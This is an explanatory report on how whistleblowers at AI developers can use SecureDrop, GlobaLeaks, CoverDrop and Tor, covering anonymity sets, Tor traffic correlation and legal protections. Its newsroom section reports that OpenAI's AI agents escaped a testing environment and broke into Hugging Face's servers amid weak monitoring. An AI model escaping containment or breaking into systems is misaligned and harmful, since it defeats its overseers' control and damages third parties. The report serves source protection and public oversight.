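# Anonymous Submission Systems for AI Safety Disclosures: SecureDrop, GlobaLeaks and Regulators' Intake Tools

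## What anonymous submission systems do and who receives AI safety disclosures

An anonymous submission system is software that lets a person send documents and messages to an organisation, and read its replies, without giving a name. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks are free, open-source systems that are more than a decade old. Newspapers such as The New York Times and The Guardian have run SecureDrop. GlobaLeaks is more widely used, and by 2023 several thousand projects had adopted it, including those of campaign groups, companies and public authorities. The person who submits material is the source, and the journalist, campaigner or official who reads it is the recipient. Each organisation runs its own instance of the software.

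Employees and contractors of AI developers are a newer group of possible sources. Some of them see safety problems before anyone outside the company does, and since 2024 several have said publicly that they cannot report those problems safely.

### The first-contact problem

A source usually has to approach a stranger before the two have agreed on a safe way to talk. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*, by Myers (2025), one of SecureDrop's developers, contrasts this with the position of a political insider, who already knows plenty of reporters and can pass something on over coffee without the meeting seeming odd. Everyone else looks up a newspaper's tips page and then emails, phones or messages somebody they have never met.

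A source's first call or email to a reporter leaves a record. The phone company logs the call, and the email provider holds the message or at least a record that it was sent. Authorities can demand those records, subpoena the reporter, or search the newsroom with a warrant. The source may therefore be identified even if the reporter does nothing wrong. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents on US mass surveillance in 2013, went to great lengths to reach the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras, and he knew far more about surveillance than most sources do.

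For someone at an AI company, the employer is usually a more immediate worry than a state with subpoena and warrant powers. The employer can own the work laptop, run the office network and log who opened which document, and it doesn't need a warrant to read those logs. A source who visits a newspaper's tips page from work may leave a record that identifies them, even before they submit anything.

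### Anonymity and confidentiality

Confidentiality and anonymity are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Under confidentiality, the recipient or the system's operator knows who the source is, or could find out, and promises not to tell. Under anonymity, neither knows or can find out from the system. A court can order a reporter to break a promise, and a thief can copy the reporter's notes, but neither can get a name that the reporter never had. According to Myers, SecureDrop's first aim is to minimise the identifying information that a news organisation ever sees.

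A source can therefore rely on a promise, the law or technology, and most rely on a combination. A promise depends on the recipient's resolve and the security of the recipient's computer. The law can reinforce that promise, for example through US constitutional limits on searches, and can forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing. But a law against retaliation mostly helps after someone has lost a job, and that person then has to prove why. Technology protects sources beforehand by preventing the identifying record from being created. Myers's employer, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, lobbies for legal protection of journalists and treats technology as the fallback for when the law fails or cannot be relied on.

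A recipient who does not know the source's identity will find it harder to judge whether a document is genuine. The recipient also cannot call the source with questions, so a useful system has to let the two exchange messages. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but it also weakens the source's legal protection, because an employee who sues over retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

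Anonymity also comes in degrees. It depends on the size of the anonymity set, which is everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, could have made a given submission. A source is fairly safe if ten thousand employees could have sent a memo, but if only five people received it, even the best software leaves five suspects. This matters a good deal at AI developers, where only a handful of people may know about a particular test result.

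### Keys, metadata and threat models

Encryption turns readable data into data that nobody can read without a key, which is in practice a very large number. In the oldest schemes, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, so the two parties have to share it secretly in advance, which strangers cannot do. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The recipient publishes the public key, which can only encrypt, and keeps the private key, which decrypts. A source who has never spoken to a newspaper can encrypt a file with the newspaper's public key, and only the holder of the private key can then open it.

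The source still has to be sure that the key on the screen belongs to the newspaper and not to an impostor. This problem, known as key distribution, is hard in general. Many designs for anonymous communication assume that both parties already have each other's keys, and some need both to be online at the same time. Neither works when the journalist does not yet know the source exists. Myers points out that a submission system has to solve only half of the problem, because journalists have no need to hide and can publish their keys. The source can send their own key with the first message.

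Where encryption happens also affects who can read the data. Encryption in transit protects data on its way between a person's device and a server, and encryption at rest protects data on the server's disk. With only these two, the server still handles readable text at some point, and whoever controls the server while it does can read that text. End-to-end encryption, which the messaging app Signal uses, prevents this because the sender's device encrypts the data and only the recipient's device can decrypt it.

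None of this hides metadata, which is data about a communication or file other than its content, such as the time, the size, the network address it came from, or the author's name that a word processor saves in a document. Metadata is often enough to identify a source. A log entry showing that one employee connected to a newspaper's submission page the night before a story ran would interest an investigator even if the message were unreadable. Tor hides the network address by passing traffic through several relays, so that no single relay has the addresses of both the sender and the destination.

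Calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it resists. A threat model describes those attackers, the powers they have, and what the system's designers assume. Signal, for example, resists attempts by a phone company or server operator to read messages, but offers very little protection against someone holding the unlocked phone. The developers of SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks both publish threat models, and much of the practical question for a source is whether those models include the attacker they fear.

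### Where the two projects came from

Both projects started when WikiLeaks, a site that collected and published leaked documents, was at its most prominent. On 15 December 2010, Fabio Pietrosanti proposed an alternative to it on a security mailing list. The idea became GlobaLeaks, software that any group could install to run its own channel. Pietrosanti, Arturo Filastò, Claudio Agosti, Giovanni Pellerano and Michele Orrù were the main figures in its early development and had a prototype to show in September 2011.

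The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, the journalist Kevin Poulsen and the security specialist James Dolan created SecureDrop, originally called DeadDrop. Swartz made the first entry in its code repository in 2011 and died in 2013, before The New Yorker launched the first instance that May under the name Strongbox. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which began as a way to get donations to WikiLeaks after payment companies refused to process them, then took over the project, renamed it SecureDrop and published the first official release in October 2013. The SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks teams each published a new version in the last days of October 2026.

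### Newsrooms, NGOs and regulators

A source can disclose information about an AI system to a newsroom, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) or a regulator. The choice of recipient affects what happens next at least as much as the software does.

A newsroom can check a disclosure against other sources, ask the company to respond and publish it, but it cannot compel anyone to answer. Publication can still prompt people with more leverage to act. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to the company on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the breach, two employees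 had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers said OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar.

Some NGOs campaign, some give sources legal help, and a few have the technical staff to judge whether a claim about a model is plausible. Most newsrooms and many public bodies lack such staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. An organisation that needs a developer's permission to do its work is in a difficult position if one of that developer's employees secretly sends it material. NGOs also cannot count on the legal protections that some countries give to journalists and their sources.

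Depending on the statute, regulators can demand documents, interview staff, impose fines and order changes, which other recipients cannot do. They can generally act only on matters their statute covers, and as public bodies they have record-keeping duties and answer to other agencies. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has opened its own reporting channel, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool.

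### Why AI staff might want such a channel

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), even though the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had endorsed the text. The signers asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public with risk-related confidential information once other processes have failed. They also asked for something closer to a submission system, a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, according to the full text reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right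 to warn*. A promise of discretion would not meet this request, because a source must be able to check that the process is anonymous.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for giving few details. The signers said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

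Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, so it can leave out those who warn of a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face breach as a test case. It is unclear whether any US law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body. The federal statute that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees, rules for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. New laws and bills on AI narrow the gap in places. Retaliation can also be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive at OpenAI who opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. OpenAI fired her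 weeks later, in January 2026. The company denied any connection and gave another reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

Some staff who used internal channels say they fared badly too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company formally warned him for sending its board a memo about security, and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the incident just before his dismissal involved a safety document he had shared with outside researchers, which he called normal practice at the time.

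In the most recent and most disputed case, OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three responded with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. An Associated Press story of 9 October, which ABC News ran as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according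 to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

OpenAI did not say in that statement which information it meant, so outsiders have little basis for deciding between the two versions. Constantin recounts later reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Signal's encryption did not hide the chats from someone inspecting the phones, where they appeared with a correspondent's name, and the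 disappearing-messages setting itself drew attention.

A submission system would not have helped these three in their ordinary work, because they dealt with outside experts under their own names, and research across companies needs conversation between people who know each other. But an employee who has watched their case unfold and now has something to report has reason to want a channel that leaves no chat on a phone and does not reveal their name to the recipient. SecureDrop's designers set out to provide such a channel for people who write to newspapers.

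A regulator, however, may be the only recipient with the power to make a developer change its practices. Regulators can also use anonymous submission systems. Italy's anti-corruption authority has taken reports through GlobaLeaks, with access over Tor, since 2018. AI staff need to know whether the regulators now asking for their disclosures, above all the EU AI Office, offer technical guarantees comparable to a newsroom's or only a promise of confidentiality.

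## How Tor hides the connection and what an observer can still see

Every device that goes online has an IP address, a number that its internet provider assigns and can usually match to a customer. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks use Tor to hide the source's IP address from the recipient. According to *Investigations in the so-called darknet* (Moßbrucker and Bongen, 2024), Tor has nearly 8,000 relays in around 50 countries and about two million daily users. Volunteers run most of the relays, and anyone, including the police, can add one.

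### A circuit, relay by relay

A source normally reaches Tor through Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox. The browser chooses three relays from a public list and builds a path, called a circuit, through them. It agrees on a separate key with each relay and encrypts everything it sends in three layers. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to pass the data next.

The first relay, the guard, sees the source's IP address and the address of the middle relay, but not which site the source is visiting. The middle relay sees only the addresses of the guard and the exit relay. The exit relay sees the middle relay and the destination, and it can read the content if the site does not use HTTPS, the standard encryption for web pages. An investigator who controls only one of the three relays therefore cannot see both the source and the destination.

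Tor Browser replaces the middle and exit relays within ten minutes but keeps the same guard for days or weeks, as heise online's *Boystown investigations* explains. If the browser picked a new guard every ten minutes, anyone running a modest share of the relays would eventually be the first hop for almost every user. With a long-lived guard, most users never connect to a hostile one, though the few who do are exposed for longer.

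An onion service removes the exit relay. The server, for example a newspaper's SecureDrop instance, picks a few relays as introduction points and keeps a circuit open to each. It then publishes a signed list of these relays, called a descriptor, in a directory that Tor relays host. The service's address, 56 characters followed by ".onion", contains its public key, so a source's browser can check that it has reached the holder of that key. The source still has to get the address from somewhere trustworthy, because the browser cannot check that the holder is the newspaper.

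To connect, the browser chooses another relay as a rendezvous point, builds a circuit to it and leaves a one-time code there. It then uses a second circuit to send one of the introduction points an encrypted message containing the rendezvous point's address and the code. The introduction point forwards the message to the service, which builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point and presents the code. The rendezvous point joins that circuit to the browser's. Six relays now lie between the source and the server, and neither end learns the other's IP address. The browser and the service encrypt their traffic with a key that only they share, so the rendezvous point cannot read the data it forwards.

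### What an ordinary web form reveals

Many organisations invite reports through a form on an ordinary HTTPS website. HTTPS hides the text of the report from anyone monitoring the connection, but other details remain visible, usually including the site's name. Before loading the site, the browser looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. On an office network, that request usually goes to a server the employer runs. The browser then normally sends the name again, unencrypted, as it opens the connection. Newer standards can encrypt both steps, but many sites do not support them, and an employer can switch them off on laptops it manages.

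The site's host sees the visitor's IP address because it needs the address to send the page. The host may choose not to keep the address, but the source can't check, so a form like this can offer confidentiality at most, not anonymity.

| Observer | HTTPS form | Onion service through Tor Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's network, or the internet provider at home | Site's name, time and amount of data | Use of Tor, time and amount of data |
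| Site's host | Visitor's IP address, time and whatever the form sends | Time and whatever the form sends |

*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) warned that opening an encrypted connection to a whistleblowing site, or merely using Tor, might be enough to start an investigation. Neither Tor nor HTTPS helps on a laptop where the employer's software records the screen.

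### What Tor leaves visible

Anyone can download the list of guards, so an employer that logs outgoing connections can easily identify Tor users. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, also offers unlisted relays called bridges, which make this harder. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a device's traffic through one company's servers, can also hide Tor use from the local network's operator, who sees a connection to the VPN instead. The VPN company can then see the connection to Tor.

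Tor also does little to hide volume and timing. It cuts data into cells of equal size, but an observer can count the cells. If someone uploads 40 MB of documents at 11 p.m., an observer of their connection can see roughly 40 MB of outgoing Tor traffic then.

SecureDrop's *Threat Model* assumes that Tor and its onion services provide anonymity, and it notes that the number of daily Tor users varies greatly by country. Tor Browser leaves traces on the source's computer that a forensic examination can find. These traces do not normally include the sites visited unless someone seizes the machine during a submission.

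### Traffic correlation

Someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection can compare the timing and size of the traffic without breaking the encryption. If a burst of data leaves a suspect's home and a burst of similar size reaches a server a fraction of a second later, and this happens repeatedly, the suspect is probably connected to that server. Tor is vulnerable to this because it forwards data almost immediately, which also makes it fast enough for browsing and chat. Relays could delay data or mix in random traffic, but that would make Tor slower.

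For years this was mostly a theoretical worry, though heise online describes an earlier case. The forum "Deutschland im Deep Web", which the authorities seized in 2017, went offline briefly every day. These outages coincided with the times when the operator's home internet provider routinely cut and renewed the connection.

In September 2024, German public broadcasters reported that police had used timing analysis against Tor users over an extended period. Moßbrucker and Bongen, two of the reporters, had seen documents showing that the method had worked four times in one investigation of the child abuse platform Boystown. They called these the first documented cases in the world. Prosecutors would neither confirm nor deny using the method, and the Federal Criminal Police Office declined to comment.

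heise online reconstructs how it probably worked. One suspect used Ricochet, a chat program that turns each user's computer into an onion service. Investigators chatted with him and so knew exactly when each of their messages went out. They also watched several hundred relays, presumably servers they had rented themselves, for packets of matching size at matching moments. Because the suspect's software kept choosing new middle relays, it was bound to choose one of theirs eventually. Suppose they had 400 of 8,000 relays and Tor chose evenly among them. The chance that *n* circuits in a row avoid all 400 is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half after 14 circuits and below 5% after 59. At ten minutes each, 59 circuits take less than ten hours. The numbers are only illustrative, and Tor's preference for fast relays would help an attacker with good servers.

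A middle relay sees the guard's address, so the investigators now knew which guard the suspect was using, and he would keep using it for a while. They also knew, from a source that remains unclear, that he was a customer of O2, a brand of the telecoms company Telefónica. A Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica to report which customers connected to that guard. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reviewed some of the documents. His summary on marx.wtf gives the order's maximum length as three months, but it took only a few days. Marx sees no legal basis for this kind of query, while Telefónica says it had to comply. The query presumably produced a short list of names, and the police then identified the suspect through ordinary investigation. A court sentenced him to many years in prison in December 2022.

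On the day of the main report, the Tor Project replied in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024) that, as far as it could tell, the police had identified one user of a long-retired version of Ricochet. That version lacked Vanguards, a protection that keeps the relays next to the guard fixed for longer. Without it, an attacker can keep forcing new circuits until a hostile relay lands in that position. Ricochet's maintained successor has had Vanguards since June 2022. The reply also complained that the reporters had shown documents to the Chaos Computer Club but not to the Tor Project.

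Marx thought this reply gave the impression that only Ricochet was affected. According to his summary, two of the four successful attacks were on ordinary onion services, including the current version 3. In an update on 10 October, the Tor Project said it could not confirm whether the affected service had Vanguards, but thought it probably did not because the attacks took place between 2019 and 2021.

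Neither side describes a case in which police identified someone who had only visited a site with Tor Browser. Marx told Linow and Muno (2024), in *Dark web*, that he saw no evidence that such visitors were at risk of this. Sources who use SecureDrop are visitors. They don't run an onion service that an investigator can message at will, and they are usually online only briefly, which isabela and pavel say makes timing analysis harder.

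Moßbrucker told Linow and Muno that submission systems are usually quiet until somebody uploads a file, often a large one. An upload to a server that receives two visits a day is easier to spot than one among hundreds on a busy site. He advised sources to use a VPN as well as Tor.

An AI developer would struggle to carry out this attack alone. Its logs cover only one end of the connection, and it would need records from the newsroom's internet provider or from Tor relays to cover the other. A state might get those records. A careless newspaper might also give the developer an approximate time to check against its logs by printing that the documents "arrived on Tuesday night".

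### How much Tor use narrows the search

An employer can use its own logs to narrow down who might have leaked a file, without correlating traffic. In an invented example, an AI developer has 3,000 staff, and a newspaper publishes an internal file that 150 of them could open. The company's network logs show that 5 of those 150 used Tor at work in the week before publication.

With no other information, each employee has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the source. The file's permissions reduce the anonymity set to 150 people, which raises each person's chance to 1 in 150. If the company also assumes that the source used Tor on its network, the set falls to 5 and each person's chance rises to 1 in 5. Those five people are then thirty times as suspect as they were before the company considered the Tor log, although at least four of them are innocent.

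The source might, however, have used a home connection that the company cannot log. Bayes' rule shows how to take that into account:

P(source | in Tor log) = P(in Tor log | source) × P(source) ÷ P(in Tor log)

For someone picked at random from the 150, P(source) is 1/150 and P(in Tor log) is 5/150. The right-hand side therefore simplifies to P(in Tor log | source) ÷ 5, so the result depends on how likely the source was to appear in the log.

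Let *h* be the probability that the source submitted from home. A source who submitted from work is certainly in the log. One who submitted from home is in it only if they also used Tor at work for another reason, and a fair guess for the probability of that is 1 in 30, the rate among all 150. So P(in Tor log | source) = (1 − *h*) + *h*/30.

| Chance that the source used a home connection (*h*) | Suspicion of each of the 5 Tor users | Suspicion of each of the other 145 |
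|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 10.3% | 0.33% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.60% |
| 100% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

If the company thinks the source was equally likely to have submitted from work or from home, each of the five Tor users is about 15 times as likely to be the source as before it checked its logs, but there is a 48% chance that none of them is. If the company is 90% sure the source submitted from home, each of the five is still about four times as likely to be the source as before. A source who submitted from home and never used Tor at work is among the other 145 and looks slightly less suspicious than before.

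The calculation assumes that all 150 people are equally likely to be the source, which real investigators would rarely accept. They might know which 12 people opened the file, or who had complained about the project. If only one of the five Tor users sent out as much data as the file contains, that may narrow the list to one person. A state that can obtain records from home internet providers can also see Tor use there, so working from home protects the source less against such a state.

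The number of other Tor users matters as much as the source's own behaviour. If 75 of the 150 used Tor at work every week, each of those 75 would have only a 1.3% chance of being the source, even with *h* at zero.

### The case against special-purpose systems

*Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses this dependence on a crowd to question whether special whistleblowing software is a good idea at all. The University of Cambridge group had set out to build a better tool, then read case studies from Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. They found that the typical source had far less cover than Edward Snowden, who could hide among tens of thousands of technical staff. The opponent was usually a medium-sized company or a public body such as a hospital, and only a handful of people, sometimes just one, had known what was going on.

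Software cannot enlarge the small group of people who could have leaked a document, known as the source's anonymity set, but using unusual software can shrink it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues argue that using Tor can severely shrink the set for anyone monitoring the network, and that a leaking app found on a seized phone may be damning in itself. They call this principle "anonymity loves company". It applies even to fairly common tools. If six people had access to a document and only one of them ever uses Signal, Signal is a poor choice for that person. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also found that newspapers' advice pages did not help sources work out the size of their own anonymity set.

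They conclude that bespoke systems may be of doubtful use and that teaching sources to use everyday tools more carefully may be more effective. A newspaper that wants special software should build it into every copy of its app.

They also model a leak as a game between a source and an adversary, in which a reporter, a regulator and public opinion affect the outcome with known probabilities. The adversary tries to unmask the source only when it expects to gain at least as much as it loses, and the source leaks only when the expected result is better than silence. Technology can make unmasking harder, but a regulator strong enough to protect the source, or a public that sides with the source, can change the result just as much. Following this reasoning, the group reports flaws it finds in payment systems to banking regulators instead of the banks, because this removes the threat of being sued.

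Everyday tools have their own drawback, as two of the same researchers acknowledged two years later. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) compared the main options and noted that Signal and WhatsApp both identified users by phone number, and that WhatsApp also kept substantial metadata about conversations. Signal now lets people hide their number behind a username, though they still need a number to register. A popular app makes its users look ordinary, but it can leave the reporter's name on the source's phone, as the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI discovered with a different contact.

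The 2022 paper nevertheless accepts the main objection to Tor. In its example, a leak that infuriates a prime minister must have come from one of 67 civil servants, and the security service looks up which of them downloaded Tor. Such an agency can also watch home connections, which largely removes the doubt that protected the five employees in the earlier invented example.

### AdLeaks: hiding in advertising traffic

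One answer is to make everyone's device send the same traffic, so that contacting a newsroom looks like reading a web page. Roth and colleagues proposed this in 2013 with AdLeaks, an advertising network whose ads contain a small program. When a reader's browser loads an ad, the program encrypts a zero with AdLeaks's public key and sends the result. A source uses a modified browser that sends an encrypted piece of a document in place of the zero. Because the encryption is randomised, even an observer who can see the entire network cannot tell the two apart.

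The system then has to find a few pieces of real data among a huge number of zeros. AdLeaks uses an encryption scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Its servers multiply many incoming messages together without being able to read them. If all the messages are zeros, the combined message decrypts to zero, and if exactly one contains data, that data is recovered intact. If two or more contain data, they collide and all of it is lost. When *k* pieces of data arrive each second and the servers pass on *m* combined messages, a given piece survives with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*k*−1). Roth and colleagues wanted the decryption machine to run on a household internet line, where they could watch it closely. That allowed 768 combined messages a second, enough for 82 pieces of data a second with a 90% chance of recovering each. The source's software adds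 redundancy when it encodes the file, so that the file can be recovered despite the losses.

Sending a document this way is slow because each message holds only 2,303 bytes of it. Roth and colleagues assumed that a typical user would trigger about 50 transmissions a day. At that rate, a 2 MB file, larger than about 70% of the disclosures they found in WikiLeaks's archives, would need around 1,010 transmissions and take about 21 days. Each reader who isn't sending a document would also upload an extra 220 KB a day. In tests on a 2011-era desktop processor, encrypting one message in the browser took between 7.5 and 29 seconds, depending on the security settings.

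AdLeaks also doesn't solve the problem of how a source can obtain the modified browser without anyone noticing. Roth and colleagues suggested putting it on discs that come with magazines, or delivering it in fragments through the ads themselves, with a short extraction script that newspapers could print. Traffic flows in one direction, so a reporter cannot ask the source questions. An attacker who takes over one of the servers that combine messages could also test whether a suspect is leaking by mixing that person's messages into a fake leak that the newspaper would want to publish. If the suspect had been sending real data, it would garble the fake, and the newspaper would not publish it. Roth and colleagues built working servers and a modified Firefox as a research prototype.

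### CoverDrop: hiding among a newspaper's readers

CoverDrop applies the same idea to a newspaper's own app and allows replies. The Guardian first deployed it in April 2025, under the name Secure Messaging. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes that version. The source needs only the app that other readers already have.

Every copy of the app sends small encrypted messages to The Guardian. After a reader closes the app, it waits for a random time, about ten minutes on average, and then sends two. Almost all of these are empty cover messages. When a source writes something, the app encrypts it and queues it in place of a cover message, so it leaves when the phone would have sent a message anyway. All messages are the same length, with room for roughly 800 characters of text.

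A real message is encrypted twice, first for a particular journalist and then for the CoverNode, a server on The Guardian's own premises. The CoverNode collects a large batch of messages, removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the cover messages and shuffles the real ones. It then adds dummy messages until the output reaches a fixed size, and publishes it. Each journalist's app downloads the whole output and tries its key on every message, but can open only those meant for that journalist. Replies follow the same process in reverse, and every reader's phone downloads them, whether or not its owner has ever contacted anyone.

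The app also protects a source whose phone is seized. Every copy creates a fixed-size file when it first runs and encrypts it with a random passphrase that nobody knows. A source who starts a conversation gets a file that looks identical and a passphrase of three words, or five on phones without a secure chip. Someone who examines the phone once cannot tell whether its owner has used the feature, though someone who secretly copies the file twice might notice that it has changed. Spyware that records the screen defeats the system altogether.

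The burden on ordinary readers is small. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues tested a 2022 prototype on a Pixel 3 phone, where creating a cover message took 7.5 milliseconds of processor time. Sending one every hour used 4.3 MB of data a month, and downloading the replies used another 3.3 MB. Hugenroth and colleagues have only estimated data use for the deployed version. Based on invented usage figures, they put downloads at up to 500 KB a day, about as much as one illustrated news story.

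The main drawbacks for sources are delay and a lack of space. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* that a message can take up to an hour to arrive, so journalists usually move the conversation to Signal or a phone call once they have established some trust. That channel then needs its own protection. The Guardian told Tobitt that the system had produced front-page stories and far better tips than any other channel, but would not name examples because these could help identify sources.

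CoverDrop also requires more trust in the newsroom than Tor does. The phone connects directly to The Guardian's systems, and anyone who obtained the CoverNode's keys and a record of incoming traffic could work out which addresses had sent real messages. Hugenroth and colleagues state that sources must trust the newspaper not to try this, so CoverDrop offers them confidentiality rather than the anonymity Tor offers. The 2022 design reduced the risk by running the CoverNode inside a sealed area of the processor, but the 2025 white paper still lists this feature as a plan. Several newspapers could also each run a CoverNode and pass messages along a chain, so that no single newspaper could identify a source, but as of March 2026 no other newsroom was believed to have adopted the system.

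The crowd is also limited to people who use the app each day, because an observer can tell an idle copy from an active one, as Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues noted in 2022. The Guardian reported a million daily users in September 2025, but an AI developer looking for a leak would count only the readers among its own suspects. If 30 of the 150 employees in the invented example had opened the app that week, and the company was certain that the source had too, each would have a 3.3% chance of being the source. That is much lower than 20%, and reading the news is easier to explain than using Tor. Still, the app is most popular in the UK and Europe, and many leading AI developers are in the United States. The Guardian also thinks quite a lot of people probably install the app just to get in touch. An employee who first installs it a few days before a story appears gets less protection from the crowd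 than a colleague who has read it for years.

CoverDrop therefore answers much of the 2020 criticism, largely by adopting its recommendation to put the tool in every copy of the app. It depends on an audience that already uses the app for something else, which few NGOs or regulators have. It also doesn't carry files, so sources who want to hand over documents have to send them by post or upload them through another system. The Guardian's journalists direct them to SecureDrop.

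## How SecureDrop receives, stores and opens a submission

SecureDrop accepts uploads of up to 500 MB. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer wants to give a newspaper an internal report showing that a model failed a safety test shortly before its release. The newspaper runs SecureDrop 2.16, the current version in autumn 2026.

### Finding the right site

The researcher needs the newspaper's onion address. Newsrooms publish it on a landing page, an ordinary web page on their public site, usually with advice for sources. In *A guide to using SecureDrop*, BBC News tells sources to avoid their home network and their employer's network and hardware, and to use the wi-fi in a library or café. SecureDrop's developers also tell sources not to use phones or tablets.

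The landing page is outside Tor, so opening it leaves the same traces as opening any other website. According to SecureDrop's list of known attacks, these include DNS requests for a newsroom's SecureDrop subdomain and logs at the content delivery networks that many sites use. Reading the software's manual online may also leave a record with an internet provider. The developers therefore suggest that sources first go to a café, install Tor Browser there, and then open instructions that the developers host as an onion service.

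A forged landing page would be worse. If an attacker has broken into the newspaper's website and replaced the onion address with their own, Tor Browser will connect to it just as it would to the real one. The researcher can check the address against the Freedom of the Press Foundation's public directory, which the attacker would also have to alter.

If the researcher's browser has JavaScript switched on, the onion site shows a banner asking them to change the security level to "Safest", as SecureDrop's *How To Submit* explains. Web pages use JavaScript to run small programs in the browser, and attackers have used it to unmask Tor users. With JavaScript off, the page cannot encrypt the report on the researcher's own computer, so the server has to encrypt it instead.

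### Seven words in place of an account

When the researcher clicks "Get Started", the server generates and displays a codename of seven random words. The researcher gives no name, email address or password. The codename is the only way to return to the conversation, and nobody can reset it, so a source who forgets it has to start over as a new source.

The developers advise sources to memorise the codename and destroy any written copy. Someone who finds the note can log in, read any replies the source has not deleted, and write to the journalists as the source, but cannot see what the source sent earlier. The note is therefore evidence that its owner visited the site, but not that they submitted anything.

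Guessing a codename is hopeless. Word lists of this kind traditionally have 7,776 words, because five rolls of a die can pick out one of 6⁵ = 7,776 entries. Seven independent choices give

7 × log₂ 7,776 = 7 × 12.92 ≈ 90.5 bits,

or about 1.7 × 10²⁷ possible codenames. sts10 (2022), in *SecureDrop docs contribution*, gives about 90 bits for the seven-word passphrases that newsroom staff use. The exact length of the list hardly matters, since 7,000 words would still give 89.4 bits.

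The server stores a hash of the codename instead of the codename itself. It computes the hash with scrypt, a one-way function designed to take a lot of time and memory. When the researcher returns and enters the codename, the server recomputes the hash and looks for a match. The server also creates a pair of encryption keys for the researcher and encrypts the private key with a secret that it can derive only from the codename. While the researcher is away, the server therefore cannot use the private key stored on its disk.

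Websites normally mix a random value, called a salt, into each user's password before hashing it, so that attackers cannot prepare a table of hashes in advance. The website finds the right salt by looking up the username, but a SecureDrop source has no username, so Zhu (2015) proposed a single salt for each SecureDrop instance. An attacker would then have to break into a newsroom's server before starting to guess, and repeat the work for the next newsroom.

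SecureDrop uses the same salts for every source on an instance, so an attacker can test each guess against all of them at once. With 1,000 sources, an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would still need about 54,000 years on average to find one codename, and scrypt makes that speed highly unrealistic.

### When the report is readable on the server

The researcher can now upload the report, type a message, or both. The form takes one file at a time, so a researcher with several documents has to combine them in a ZIP archive or upload them separately.

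Tor encrypts the upload until it reaches the server, which decrypts it and passes the readable report to SecureDrop's web application. The application encrypts the report with the newspaper's public key, known as the Submission Key, and writes only the encrypted version to disk. The matching private key is on a different machine in the newsroom, so the server cannot open the report once it is encrypted.

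The SecureDrop server holds a submission in readable form for a time. In *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, Femmer and Sesterhenn (2026) show an upload request with readable text and conclude that SecureDrop does not have end-to-end encryption. Femmer and Sesterhenn, of the German security firm X41 D-Sec, were auditing the journalists' software, but they recommended a separate audit of the server because a break-in there would do the most damage.

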